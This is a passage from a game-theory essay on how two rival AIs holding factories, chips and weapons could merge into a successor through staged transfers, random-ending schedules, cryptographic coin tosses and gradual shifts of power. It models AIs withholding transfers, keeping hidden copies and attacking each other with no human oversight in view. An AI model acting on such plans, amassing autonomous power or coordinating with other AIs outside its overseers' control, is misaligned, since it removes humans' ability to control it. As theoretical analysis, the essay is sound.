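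Using the same payoffs as the investment example, they found that if ε is 1 per cent of the total benefit, the parties need 18 rounds, compared with 50 if all instalments are equal. If ε is 5 per cent, they need 7 rounds instead of 10. Impatient parties need more rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the number rises from 18 to 50 when ε is 1 per cent, and from 7 to 9 when ε is 5 per cent.

An exchange can be much shorter if its last act is almost no trouble for one party and matters a lot to the other. Martin and Schlag illustrate this with the ferryman of Greek myth who carries the dead across the river Styx. A passenger who pays in advance may never be taken across, and one who is already ashore has no reason to pay. The ferryman should row to the dock, collect the fare and only then let the passenger off. Letting the passenger off takes hardly any effort, so the passenger can trust the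 ferryman to do it.

Two AIs could arrange their last transfer in this way, with B giving up something that it has little use for but A badly needs. But in the model, a party can only continue or stop. A real ferryman might demand a second fare at the dock, and B might likewise demand more before making the last transfer.

### When more steps do harm

In the models so far, the parties answer any breach, however small, by ending cooperation altogether. In *Escalating games*, Dubovik and Parakhonyak (2018) asked what happens if they can't. They start from a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0 per round if both cooperate and −3 if both fight. A player who attacks a cooperator gets 2 in that round. An attacker therefore gains 2 once and then loses 3 in every later round, so cooperation holds if the discount factor is at least 0.4.

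They then add a middle level of conflict, such as a cyberattack. A player who launches one against a cooperator gets 1, and if both launch them, each gets −1. The victim can reply only at the same level, perhaps because Congress would not authorise a war over a single cyberattack. The attacker gains 1 at first and loses 1 in each later round, so the small attack is worthwhile only if the discount factor is below 0.5. Once both players are at the middle level, a full attack gains 2 and loses 2 in each later round, so it is also worthwhile only below 0.5. Two players with a discount factor of 0.45 would have cooperated in the simpler game, but with the middle level added they escalate to full conflict.

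Schelling expected small steps to help, because a threat of a small response is easier to believe. Dubovik and Parakhonyak reply that such a response may be believable but still too weak to deter a breach. They prove that if no response exceeds the breach, then for any discount factor below 1 there is a game with enough intermediate levels that full conflict is the only stable outcome.

The proof uses payoffs that make small breaches unusually profitable for their size. Applying the proof's formula to the example above shows how much patience the players need as the steps get smaller.

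| Steps between full cooperation and full conflict | Gain from a breach of one step | Cost per later round of a matching response | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.3 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.000003 | 0.985 |

Splitting the transfer into a thousand times as many steps makes the matching response a thousand times weaker but the gain from a breach only a hundred times smaller. The halving schedule avoids this mismatch because its gain and punishment shrink at the same rate.

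Intermediate levels don't always do damage. Dubovik and Parakhonyak point out that if payoffs change in a straight line from one level to the next, the players need no more patience than before. A large drop in payoffs at some level can also stop the escalation there, if the players are patient enough. They contrast their result with the game theorists Friedman and Samuelson's earlier finding that small punishments can sustain cooperation. Friedman and Samuelson make the punishment proportional to what the cheat gained, whereas Dubovik and Parakhonyak tie it to how far the cheat moved.

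### How merging AIs would answer a small breach

The harsher assumption initially seems to suit a merger better. An AI doesn't need permission from a legislature, and it can punish its rival without attacking, by making no more transfers. If B hands over 34 instead of 35 at turn 3 of the halving schedule, A can call off all the remaining transfers.

But A might not want to halt. Suppose it expects B to keep that 1 for good but otherwise follow the schedule. Finishing the merger is then still worth 2.5 more to A than halting it, so A is better off overlooking the missing 1. If B knows this, it may hold back a little more on each turn. A will halt only if it thinks that overlooking one shortfall will lead B to hold back more. The threat to halt can be believable, because once each AI expects the other to stop, neither gains by carrying on alone. But both would gain by agreeing to start again,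 and two AIs that can negotiate a merger can presumably negotiate restarting it.

Honest mistakes also push the parties towards a milder rule. A shipment might arrive late, or the two sides might measure the same transfer differently. Neither would want to lose the whole merger over a discrepancy of a tenth of a per cent, so they would probably agree that one side's shortfall entitles the other to hold back the same amount. This is close to the limited response that Dubovik and Parakhonyak studied. However, their players can cooperate fully from the start and face the same choices every round, while merging AIs can only move towards completion.

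The danger of the milder rule depends on what a small holding is worth. If an AI that keeps 1 per cent of its assets gains about 1 per cent of what it would gain by keeping them all, matching its shortfall should be enough, and finer steps do no harm. If a small reserve of weapons could change the outcome of a war, matching the amount withheld would be far too weak. The parties would then have to base the penalty on what the breach gained, as in Friedman and Samuelson's version. They would need to agree in advance on what each slice is worth to a party that keeps it, which is much harder to measure than its size.

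## Schedules in which nobody knows the last step

Backward induction starts from a last step that both parties can foresee. An endless schedule has no such step. Two AIs could also use a schedule that ends at a moment neither can foresee. Each transfer might then be the last, or it might bring another in return, and a party that withholds it gives up that chance.

In *Disarmament Games*, Deng and Conitzer (2017) worked out when this is enough to keep two rivals going. They studied players who, in stages, give up the means of hurting each other, such as countries reducing their arsenals or companies signing away patents they could use against each other.

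### Lowering the cap on betrayal

Their main example is one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. A player who betrays a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0. Before they play, the two take turns lowering their caps, which are the highest probabilities with which they may betray. Both caps start at 1, and a lowered cap can't be raised again. Either player can stop this process on its turn, and they then play the game under the current caps.

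Deng and Conitzer suggest that a cap can also represent the share of a player's resources that it can still use. Lowering a cap is then much like handing assets to a successor.

Whatever the caps, each player does best by betraying as often as its own cap allows. A player with cap p whose rival has cap q can therefore expect

3 + p − 3q

A player's payoff falls by 0.1 when it cuts its own cap by 0.1 and rises by 0.3 when its rival makes the same cut. Each player gets 1 if both caps are at 1, and 3 if both are at 0.

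If both players know which cut is the last, the process unravels by backward induction. Neither cap ever moves, and both players end up with 1.

Now suppose the players toss a coin after every cut. With probability δ it lands heads, and they stop cutting and play. Otherwise they go on. (Here δ is the chance of stopping, not the discount factor as in the last section.) At each turn, a player multiplies its cap by some number k between 0 and 1.

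The first player pays for its cut immediately. With probability 1 − δ the process continues, and the second player makes a cut of the same size, which is worth three times as much to the first player as its own cut cost. So the first player is willing to go on if 3(1 − δ) is at least 1, which means that δ is at most 2/3. The second player gets less in return, because the next cut by the first player is only k times as large as the one the second player has just made. It is willing to go on if 3k(1 − δ) is at least 1, or

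k ≥ 1 / (3(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.1, k must be at least 0.37, so each player can give up to 63 per cent of its remaining cap in one turn. The formula for this minimum is the same as Lockwood and Thomas's for the fastest safe path, with the chance of continuing in place of the discount factor.

The table shows what happens at that fastest pace if the coin stops the process early.

| Coin stops the process after step | Chance | First player's cap | Second player's cap | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
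|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| 3 | 8.1% | 0.14 | 0.37 | 2.03 | 2.96 |
| 4 | 7.3% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| 5 | 6.6% | 0.05 | 0.14 | 2.64 | 2.98 |
| 6 | 5.9% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.90 | 2.90 |

On average the first player gets 2.53 and the second 2.89, more than the 1 they would each get by refusing. But the first player runs a 10 per cent risk of ending up with 0.37, which is worse than refusing. A coin that lands heads less often reduces that risk but makes the process longer. With δ = 0.01, it takes 100 steps on average instead of 10.

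The merger model of the earlier sections has tighter limits, because a party gains only 1.5 times as much from the other's transfer as it loses from its own. The chance of stopping must then be at most a third. With δ = 0.1, k must be at least 0.74, so each AI can hand over up to about a quarter of what it still holds at each turn.

### What the coin can't do

When the coin lands heads, both AIs have to keep whatever they have left. If heads instead told them to hand over the rest and shut down, the schedule would fail, because everyone would know that the next transfer was the last. At the fastest pace with δ = 0.1, the remainders average 10 per cent for the first player and 19 per cent for the second. With δ = 0.01 they fall to about 1 and 2 per cent, but they never reach zero, so both original AIs still exist after the merger, each with a little of its own.

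The stop also has to be final. After the coin lands heads, both players would usually gain from restarting to reach a lower pair of caps. If they expect to restart, the schedule again has no end.

Assets that come in whole units cause a worse problem. Suppose the two AIs have a million chips each and must hand over at least one chip at every step. They can't make more than two million transfers, however the coin falls. Both know the merger must end by then, so it unravels from that point, as in Rasmusen's games that must finish before a fixed date.

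One way round this is to divide the right to use a chip instead of the chip itself. Deng and Conitzer give the example of a player who makes an action impossible in cloudy weather. If it is cloudy 30 per cent of the time, the player can take that action at most 70 per cent of the time. An AI could surrender its last chip in the same way, by gradually lowering the chance that it can use the chip. The steps can be arbitrarily small because probabilities have no smallest unit, but building a lock that enforces them would be harder than taking the chip away.

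### How much the players can achieve

Deng and Conitzer proved a result for two players that resembles the "folk theorem" of repeated games but applies to a game played only once. A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does, which in the prisoner's dilemma above is 1. If some combination of strategies would give each player more than its security level, the players can reach an equilibrium in which each gets at least its payoff from that combination. They do this by lowering caps without a fixed end.

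If the players tolerate small errors, they can stop after a fixed number of rounds. That number is inversely proportional to the error, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many rounds.

The theorem requires caps that can fall by any amount. If players can only give up an action completely, it fails for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because whoever gives up betrayal first has nothing left to bargain with. Sometimes a third option makes giving up an action completely work. In another of the paper's examples, each player also has an option called Painful, which is bad for both sides. If the first player gives up betrayal and the second keeps it, the first player's best reply is Painful, and both get 0.5. The second player does better by giving up betrayal too, after which both cooperate and get 3. This schedule has two steps and a known end, and it is safe because the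 player who gives up betrayal first can still use Painful to spoil the other's gains.

*Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) moved closer to real disarmament by letting players give up weapons instead of strategies. In one example, each of two players has a weapon that adds 1 to its user's payoff and subtracts 2 from the other player's. If both use their weapons, each ends up with −1. Neither will scrap a whole weapon first, but they can take turns scrapping half of what remains.

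Halving only just works here. The second player gives up something worth 1 and gets back a cut half as large but worth 2 per unit, so it breaks even. If a coin toss might stop the process before the return cut, the second player loses slightly on average by continuing. With a 10 per cent chance of stopping, the players would have to keep at least 56 per cent of their weapons at each turn instead of half.

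The 2018 theorem covers any number of players. It is also faster than the 2017 theorem, because each tenfold gain in precision adds a fixed number of rounds instead of multiplying the number of rounds by ten. Unlike the earlier theorem, it covers subgame-perfect equilibria, in which players would carry out every threat they make. As with the endless schedules, an equilibrium in which nobody gives up anything always exists alongside the good ones. Deng and Conitzer think players would find the better one in practice, which seems reasonable for two AIs that can talk beforehand.

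### A danger in the middle

So far the hard step has always been the last one. Deng and Conitzer also give an example in which the trouble comes halfway. They change a single number, so that a player who betrays a cooperator gets 12 instead of 4. A player with cap p whose rival has cap q can now expect

3 + 9p − 3q − 8pq

The table shows what each player gets if the process stops when the caps are equal.

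| Both caps | Payoff to each player if the process stops |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.92 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 3.52 |
| 0 | 3 |

With both caps at one half, the four combinations of cooperation and betrayal are equally likely, so a player expects the average of 3, 0, 12 and 1, which is 4. Continuing to full cooperation would bring only 3, so a player whose turn comes at that point stops. The same is true whenever the two caps are equal and between 0 and 0.75.

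The players also can't jump over the dangerous stretch, because they take turns and one of them has to jump first. If both caps stand at 0.75 and one player cuts straight to zero, the other can stop the process there and expect 9.75. Even a tiny cut below 0.75 lets the rival expect more than 3 from stopping. Smaller steps don't help, because the danger depends on the position the players have reached, not on the size of the step they took to get there.

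The obstacle does no harm in this game. Both players prefer 4 to 3, so they can aim for caps of 0.5 and stay there. In Deng and Conitzer's schedule, the caps fall from 1 to 0.73, 0.63, 0.58 and so on towards 0.5. Their theorem still holds because it guarantees a level of payoff, not complete disarmament. If the players wanted exactly 3 each, they could stop at caps of 0.75.

Two merging AIs couldn't count on such an attractive halfway point. It is attractive in the example because one player's betrayal of a cooperator produces 12 in total, twice what full cooperation produces. A half-finished merger would likewise have to be worth more to the two AIs together than a finished one, which is hard to believe when both still have to guard against each other. More plausibly, whoever breaks off first at the halfway point gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Neither could then safely stay there,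 and if both foresaw this, neither would begin.

The danger comes from the last term of the formula, −8pq, which makes the value of one player's cap depend on the other's. In the original game that term is zero. The 2018 paper assumes that the effects of different weapons add up, and Deng and Conitzer proved that no such hump can arise under that assumption. If the start and finish of a schedule are both safe, so is every point on the straight line between them. They add that a much weaker assumption would be enough, but some assumption of this kind is necessary, because hiding the last step with a coin doesn't stop a player from gaining by a breach in the middle of the schedule.

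### Hiding the step that counts

Cryptographers reached the same ideas through a different problem. In secret sharing, a dealer splits a secret, such as a password, into pieces so that a certain number of people must pool their pieces to recover it. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, asked what happens if each person wants to learn the secret but prefers that few others do.

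If three people hold the pieces and all three must broadcast at the same moment, none of them will, because sending your piece doesn't affect what you receive and may help the others. Halpern and Teague proved that even with more rounds, nobody ever sends anything if everyone knows an upper limit on the length of the procedure. They noted that all the standard procedures for joint computation among distrustful parties had such a limit.

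Their solution uses rounds that may or may not reveal the secret. Each of the three people privately tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. A short exchange of messages then reveals only whether the number of heads is odd. A person sends their piece only if the number is odd and their own coin landed heads. So if the number is odd, either all three send their pieces and everyone learns the secret, or one person sends a piece that is useless by itself. In the second case, or if the number is even, the dealer issues new pieces and they try again.

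Someone who is supposed to send a piece can't tell whether the other two are also sending theirs. If they are, withholding the piece means learning the secret alone. If they aren't, they notice the missing piece and stop for good, and nobody learns anything. When α is small, the second case is much more likely, so cheating isn't worth the risk.

The procedure is slow, taking 5/α³ rounds on average. Suppose that learning the secret together is worth 1 to each person and never learning it is worth 0. If learning it alone is worth 5, α has to be below 1/3, so the procedure takes more than 135 rounds on average. If learning it alone is worth 101, α has to be below 1/11, and the average rises above 6,655 rounds.

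Halpern and Teague thought that no such method could work for two people, which would have ruled it out for a merger of two AIs. Gordon and Katz (2006), in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*, disproved this by giving a method for two. But *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing* proves that any method for two parties depends on knowing how much each would gain from cheating, or at least a limit on it. An AI with a great deal to gain would have a reason to understate that gain. Kol and Naor, in *Games For Exchanging Information*, also found that some of the most desirable properties cannot be achieved if the parties' values come from a bounded range.

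Dummy rounds also suit secrets better than factories, because an AI gives up nothing by sending a useless piece of a password but loses any factory it hands over. The method could work for assets controlled by a cryptographic key. Two AIs might lock their weapons or computers so that only the right key transfers control to the successor, then exchange possible keys until one turns out to be real. They would learn which round was the last only after it was over. This avoids the problem with the coin, where the signal to stop left both sides still holding some of their assets.

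### How small a cheat's advantage can get

For one simple task, cryptographers know almost exactly how much adding rounds can reduce the advantage of cheating. Two parties want to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages, and either may quit partway through. If one quits, the other must still name a result, since otherwise a party could cancel any toss it was about to lose.

*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proves that in any two-party coin-flipping procedure with r rounds, one party can shift the other's result away from 50:50 by at least 1/(8r + 2). The proof compares the parties' fallback results, which are the results they would name if the exchange broke off at a given point. Before the first message, the fallback results are independent, so for a fair coin they agree half the time, and at the end they always agree. The rate of agreement therefore rises from a half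 to one over 2r messages, so some message must raise it by at least 1/(4r). At that point one party knows something about the result that the other doesn't, and it can quit if it dislikes its own fallback result.

Cleve described 4r + 1 simple ways of quitting early and showed that their average effect is at least 1/(8r + 2), so at least one of them must have an effect that large. The cheat only has to follow the rules and choose when to leave, without breaking any codes.

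For more than twenty years, the best known procedures with r rounds let a cheat gain an advantage of about 1/√r, or roughly 3 percentage points for 1,000 rounds. In *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, Moran, Naor and Segev (2009) reduced this to about 1/(4r), or 0.025 percentage points for the same number of rounds. That is within a factor of two of Cleve's limit.

In the simpler version of their procedure, a preliminary computation picks one of the r rounds at random and hides the choice from both parties. Before that round, each party receives an independent random bit in every round. From that round onwards, both receive the same bit, which is the result. If one party quits, the other is left with the bit from the previous round. Quitting therefore makes a difference only in the chosen round, and since all the bits look alike, a cheat has at most one chance in r of quitting then. Choosing at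 random which party learns the result first further halves the advantage.

The two parties can do the preliminary computation without an outside dealer. Neither gains anything by quitting during it, because neither has learned anything about the result by then. Adding honest outsiders would still help, because a completely fair toss is possible when most participants are honest. Without an honest majority, Cleve's limit applies to larger groups too, and *Fair Coin Flipping* (Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) studies how close many parties can get to it.

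A merger might need such a toss, because the two AIs in the steel example have to draw lots for the successor's goal, with odds of 0.7 to 0.3. The general form of the theorem by Moran and colleagues limits the distortion of an r-round draw to about 0.21/r. With 1,000 rounds and 100 tons of steel at stake, a cheat could gain about 0.02 tons.

Cleve's bound also makes "arbitrarily fine" more precise. With enough rounds, the parties can bring a cheat's gain below any amount greater than zero. But no finite number of rounds brings the gain to zero, and to halve it they must double the rounds. The bound strictly applies only to coin tossing, though the reason behind it is quite general. If two parties must get from one state to a very different one in r steps, at least one step must be as large as the average.

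A small advantage from cheating does less damage in a coin toss than in a staged transfer. The honest party in a coin toss gives nothing up, and its odds stay very close to fair even against the best possible cheat, so it has no reason to refuse at the start. In a transfer, a party that expects the other to stop would lose whatever it hands over next.

The hidden round is also an odd kind of small step, because in it a party goes from knowing nothing about the result to knowing it completely. That jump is as large with a million rounds as with ten, and extra rounds only make the hidden one harder to find. The procedure has a decisive step that someone who knew the full schedule could identify, but the parties don't know the schedule, so they face the same slight temptation in every round.

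### Time without a next-to-last moment

In the limit of ever finer steps, two AIs transfer their assets to the successor continuously while watching each other, and if one stops, the other stops too. Suppose the transfer ends at noon. Backward induction would start at noon and move to the moment just before it, but no such moment exists, because there is always another time between any earlier time and noon. Backward induction therefore can't continue past its first step.

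Continuous time seems to avoid unravelling, but it also removes some things the parties need. *Continuous Time Game Theory* (Stinchcombe, 2013) points out that no moment has a next moment, which makes it hard to say what a strategy tells a player to do. For example, a party might have the rule "keep transferring as long as you have always transferred so far". If it transfers up to and including 11:00 and withholds at every later time, it seems to break the rule. But at any time after 11:00, it had already been withholding a little earlier, so the rule no longer told it to transfer, and there is no first moment at which it broke the rule.

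Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, dealt with this by treating continuous time as ordinary steps on an infinitely fine grid. They admitted only strategies whose outcomes converge as the grid gets finer, whichever sequence of grids one uses. They proved that every subgame-perfect equilibrium in continuous time has a close counterpart on any sufficiently fine grid. The counterpart is an epsilon-equilibrium, in which players may be passing up small gains.

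Stinchcombe's later draft shows how much depends on that qualification. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 for joint cooperation, 0 for joint betrayal, 4 for betraying a cooperator and −1 for being betrayed. Suppose they play once a second for an hour, and each player's score is its average payoff. If both cooperate until the other betrays, a player gains most by betraying in the final second, which adds 1/3,600 to its score. If players take any gain, however small, the same reasoning applies to each earlier second, so they betray throughout and score 0. If they ignore a gain of 0.0003, they can cooperate throughout and score 3. The gain from betraying in the last step shrinks towards zero as the steps get shorter, and in continuous time it is zero.

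Continuous time describes what happens when the last gain is too small to matter, which is Radner's assumption in another form, so it doesn't refute the unravelling argument. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) found that people cooperate far more in continuous time, though *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty* (Calford and Oprea, 2017) reports that the effect fades as reactions slow down.

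Machines also take time to react. Even light needs about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth, and checking that a factory has really changed hands takes much longer. In a continuous merger, the effective size of a step is the rate of transfer multiplied by the time a party needs to notice that the other has stopped. If two AIs each transfer 100 units over 1,000 hours and each needs six minutes to detect a breach, either can withhold 0.01 units before the other reacts. If detection takes a day, it can withhold 2.4 units, and dividing the transfer into smaller steps does not reduce that amount.

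### What the parties would have to trust

Every schedule with a random end needs a coin that neither party can control or predict. If B can tell that the coin will land heads after its next transfer, it will know that transfer is the last and won't make it. Weather may be random enough for people, but perhaps not for an AI that forecasts it well. The two AIs could make their own coin instead. Each commits to a secret bit, both reveal their bits, and the result depends on whether the bits match. This old procedure, which Moran and colleagues trace to Manuel Blum, is fair as long as neither party quits before the end. That is enough here because a party that quits during the toss halts the process, which it could have done anyway at its next turn, so it gains nothing that the schedule hasn't already allowed for.

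The caps must also bind. In both papers by Deng and Conitzer, a player who has given something up can't get it back. They left re-arming for later research, along with players who can't observe each other's disarmament clearly. For an AI the two problems are connected, because it might keep a hidden copy of software it claims to have deleted, or secretly build new chips to replace the ones it gave away. The formula for k assumes that a missing cut brings the process to an immediate halt. If a breach goes unnoticed with probability m, a player who withholds its transfer still receives the next one with probability m(1 − δ). The threat of a halt then protects only the remaining share, 1 − m, of the return, and the condition becomes

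3k(1 − δ)(1 − m) ≥ 1

With δ = 0.1, the players can tolerate m of up to about 0.63, but only if k is almost 1, so that they give up almost nothing at each turn. In the merger model, the limit is about 0.26, so no choice of k makes the schedule safe if the rival would miss more than about a quarter of all breaches.

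## Whether the balance of power shifts smoothly

An AI that hands over one per cent of its assets doesn't necessarily give up one per cent of its power. A warehouse of spare chips might make no difference in a war, while a missile defence system of the same price might decide it. If a breach leads to war, a party's disagreement payoff depends on its chance of winning, which may change much faster or slower than its holdings. Transferring assets in small increments therefore keeps the temptation to breach small only if each transfer also shifts power by a small amount.

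Political scientists know this problem from rivalries between states, which bargain over land that also supplies the soldiers and factories for the next war.

### Concessions that strengthen a rival

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), Fearon modelled two states, A and B, that divide all their territory between them. In each period A proposes a new division, and B either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes all the territory permanently. A wins with probability p(x), where x is the share A held in the previous period, because A has had no time to turn its latest gain into military strength. If B accepts, A enters the next period with a larger share and better odds of winning a war.

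One might expect B to refuse even the smallest concession, since A will use it to extract another. Fearon proved that the two never fight if three conditions hold:

1. Neither side has an appetite for risk, so each likes a certain share at least as much as a gamble with the same average.
2. The parties can divide the territory as finely as they like.
3. The function p is continuous, so a small enough change in territory makes only a small change in the odds.

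If B accepts a demand, it gets another period of peace on the land it still holds and delays the losses of a war, but its odds in any later war get worse. When p is continuous, A can always find a demand small enough that the benefits to B make up for the worse odds. A prefers making that demand to provoking a war, because war is destructive and A keeps whatever peace saves.

The demands have to be very small. Let δ be the discount factor again, let the use of all the territory for one period be worth 1, and let a war cost B an amount c. If A's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, A can take

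c(1 − δ)²

in each period. With c = 1 and δ = 0.9, that is one per cent of the territory. Starting from an even split, B disappears after 50 periods without a war. With δ = 0.99 the slice shrinks to a hundredth of a per cent, and B lasts for 5,000 periods. If the territory had no military value, A could demand c(1 − δ) straight away, which is 10 per cent when δ is 0.9. B's fear of later demands slows the concessions down but doesn't stop them.

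Other models support the idea of conceding in small amounts. In *The Slippery Slope of Concession*, Hirshleifer, Boldrin and Levine (2009) found that the likely loser can always avoid a wasteful conflict this way, provided both sides know the same facts and discount the future at the same rate. According to Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, a steady stream of payments keeps the peace better than a single large one, because an aggressor that attacks loses the remaining payments. In Schwarz and Sonin's model, a peaceful settlement may not exist if the parties dislike risk, whereas Fearon's result allows for parties that dislike risk.

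### How small a slice has to be

Territory and computers come in units, so suppose B can't give up less than one. It can fight now, or give up the unit and fight in the next period. If it gives up the unit, it can't count on doing better than it would by fighting in the next period, because A will keep pressing until B is indifferent between accepting and fighting.

Let p₀ be A's chance of winning before the concession, and let p and x be A's chance and share after it. If the parties are neutral towards risk, fighting now is worth this much to B, averaged over all periods with later ones counting for less:

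1 − p₀ − c(1 − δ)

Giving up the unit and fighting one period later is worth

(1 − δ)(1 − x) + δ(1 − p − c(1 − δ))

B fights now if the first amount is larger. Rearranging the terms gives Fearon's condition in a more useful form:

p − p₀ > (1 − δ)(p − x) + c(1 − δ)²

The left side is the rise in A's odds from a single step, and the right side is what B gains by waiting. The gap p − x is how much more B holds than its military strength would justify, and waiting lets B keep that excess for one more period. The last term is the benefit of delaying the war's losses by one period.

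The table shows the largest rise B will accept in A's odds when p − x is 0.1 and c is 1. The last column assumes that p − x stays at 0.1 throughout.

| Discount factor | Largest rise in A's odds per step | Steps needed to shift the odds by 10 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0011 | 91 |
| 0.999 | about 0.0001 | about 990 |
| 0.9999 | about 0.00001 | about 9,990 |

A unit that shifts the odds by 0.001 is small enough for parties with a discount factor of 0.99, but about ten times too large if the discount factor is 0.999. However small the smallest unit is, it is too large for sufficiently patient parties. In Lockwood and Thomas's model of gradual cooperation, patience allowed faster transfers because a patient party cared more about future rewards. Here a concession weakens B permanently and gives it only one more period of peace, so the more B cares about the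 future, the less attractive conceding is. An AI that expects to exist for millions of years would need much smaller steps than a government that thinks a few years ahead.

Making the steps more frequent doesn't avoid this limit. Fearon points out that a period has to include the time a party needs to turn its gains into power, as well as the time to answer an offer. Suppose the parties discount the future by one per cent a year and B would lose one year's use of everything in a war. With yearly steps, A's odds can rise by 0.0011 per step. With monthly steps, the limit per step falls to about a twelfth of that, so the total for the year stays the same. The parties therefore have to limit the speed at which power shifts. At the maximum speed in this example, a shift of 10 percentage points would take about 90 years.

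In Fearon's model, a step that is too large leads to war only if A is dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight than live with the present division forever. If A is content, the division stays as it is. When the units are too large given the parties' patience, a rough balance of power and an extreme imbalance are both peaceful, while a moderate imbalance brings war. If two AIs in this position were evenly matched, their merger would be more likely to stall than to turn violent.

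### When one holding tips the balance

If p is discontinuous, finer steps can't help. In Fearon's example, two states have their capitals on opposite sides of a river. A state that controls all of its own bank can defend itself well. If it loses even a strip of that bank, its rival can cross quickly and conquer the rest.

Suppose the border runs along the river, but A has the better army and would win a war with probability 0.6. A is dissatisfied with half the land, so B would like to offer a little more. But holding any strip on B's side would raise A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 1. Both would prefer a deal in which A takes a narrow strip and stops to a war, but B can't trust A to stop, because A would have every reason to continue once it had crossed. So B fights while it still has a chance. Crossing the river is a decisive step because taking even a little land there makes A's disagreement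 payoff jump.

For AIs, the equivalent of the river might be the only network that can detect an incoming missile attack. If B hands over its assets one per cent at a time, one of those transfers will include the network, and the other ninety-nine may hardly matter.

In Fearon's model a jump of any size can cause a war if the parties are patient enough. This is less alarming than it sounds, because it depends on how the model treats the cost of war. The parties pay that cost once, so it becomes trivial beside an endless future. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumed instead that war permanently destroys a fraction d of everything. If the party that is losing strength makes the offers, and so keeps what peace saves, a jump has to be at least

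d / (1 − d)

before patient parties are sure to fight. If war destroys a tenth of everything, that is a jump of 0.11. In the steel example, where war would waste 40 of the 100 tons, it is 0.67. But if the dissatisfied party makes the offers, even a small jump can still cause a war. A merger can therefore tolerate larger jumps if the party that loses strength receives most of the benefit of peace.

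The same formula applies when power shifts for reasons other than concessions. Suppose A has a 0.3 probability of winning a war today but will soon be stronger, and that war destroys a tenth of everything. By fighting now, B can expect 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63 of the total. If A's odds are about to rise to 0.5, A will insist on at least 0.5 × 0.9 in later periods, which leaves B with 0.55, so B attacks if it is patient. If A's odds will rise only to 0.4, waiting leaves B with 0.64, so B stays at peace. A would gladly compensate B for waiting, but it can't commit to keep doing so once it is stronger.

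Powell also applied this reasoning to surprise attacks. A party that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts the odds even though no resources have moved. If war destroys a tenth of everything, peace is no longer safe between two evenly matched parties once striking first raises a party's chance of winning from 50 to about 56 per cent. This could be a serious problem for merging AIs, because they need access to each other's systems to check transfers, and that access might make a surprise attack more effective.

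Powell also rejected the common view that indivisible stakes are a separate cause of war. Rivals who can't divide a fortress could still draw lots for it, but the loser may refuse to accept the result, as in the earlier example of the ten-sided die. So an indivisible asset doesn't by itself rule out a merger, but the parties need a way to hold each other to an agreement about who gets it.

The AIs may be able to avoid a sudden shift in the balance of power by making two opposite shifts at once. For example, if each has a missile warning network, A gains a large advantage when B gives up its network first, but the balance barely moves if both networks shut down in the same minute. The danger is then limited to the exchange itself, when an AI that delays by a few seconds might gain as much as one that refuses outright.

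### Steep and shallow curves

A curve can be continuous and still be so steep that it hardly matters. Fearon suggests a formula for the chance that a party with a share x of all resources wins a war:

xᵃ / (xᵃ + (1 − x)ᵃ)

The exponent a measures how strongly a lead in resources affects the outcome. If a is above 1, a small lead produces a disproportionate advantage, which Fearon treats as a form of offence dominance. If a is below 1, a weaker party can hold out well against a stronger one, which is defence dominance.

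| Party's share of resources | Chance of winning, a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 3 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 49% | 47% | 40% |
| 45% | 47% | 45% | 35% | 12% |
| 40% | 45% | 40% | 23% | 2% |
| 25% | 37% | 25% | 4% | almost 0 |

Near an even split, losing one per cent of the resources lowers a party's chance of winning by half a percentage point when a is 0.5 and by ten percentage points when a is 10. Nobody knows how steep the curve would be in a war between AIs. Attacks on software might favour whichever side has slightly more computing power, but a program with copies hidden in thousands of places might be very hard to destroy.

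The slope also determines where a series of concessions ends. Suppose the curve is simplified to a straight line near the middle, with δ = 0.9 and c = 0.1, and each percentage point of territory adds two percentage points to the odds of winning. If A starts with 55 per cent of the territory, B concedes a little each period and has nothing left after 30 periods. They never fight, because B never does worse by accepting A's demand than by going to war. If each percentage point of territory adds only half a percentage point to the odds, A drifts back from 55 per cent to 52 and both survive. Under defence dominance, a party that concedes loses strength more slowly than it loses territory, so it becomes less willing to concede more.

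Fearon showed that this pattern hardly depends on who makes the offers, as long as the same side always makes the concessions. A smooth shift in power can therefore meet every condition for peace and still end with the weaker side losing everything. If A can reopen the terms of a merger whenever it gains an advantage, B's weight in the successor's utility function might shrink a little with every transfer.

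The parties are much safer if they settle the weights at the start and neither can change them alone. In the steel example, a completed merger gives A 70 tons and B 30, while a war would leave 60 tons for the winner. A would lose by fighting even if it were certain to win. B would gain only if its chance of winning rose from the initial 0.3 to above 0.5. With fixed weights, even a large jump in power does no harm as long as B's chance of winning stays below 0.5.

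### Shifts that come from outside

In a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell admits that the rapid shift in power needed to cause a war seems very large. A state that sees its position worsening can usually offset part of the loss by spending more on weapons. The best statistical evidence that the survey cites comes from American state politics, where a few seats can decide who controls a legislature. Powell thinks this evidence has limited relevance to places with weak institutions, and two AIs with no authority above them would have weaker institutions than any state.

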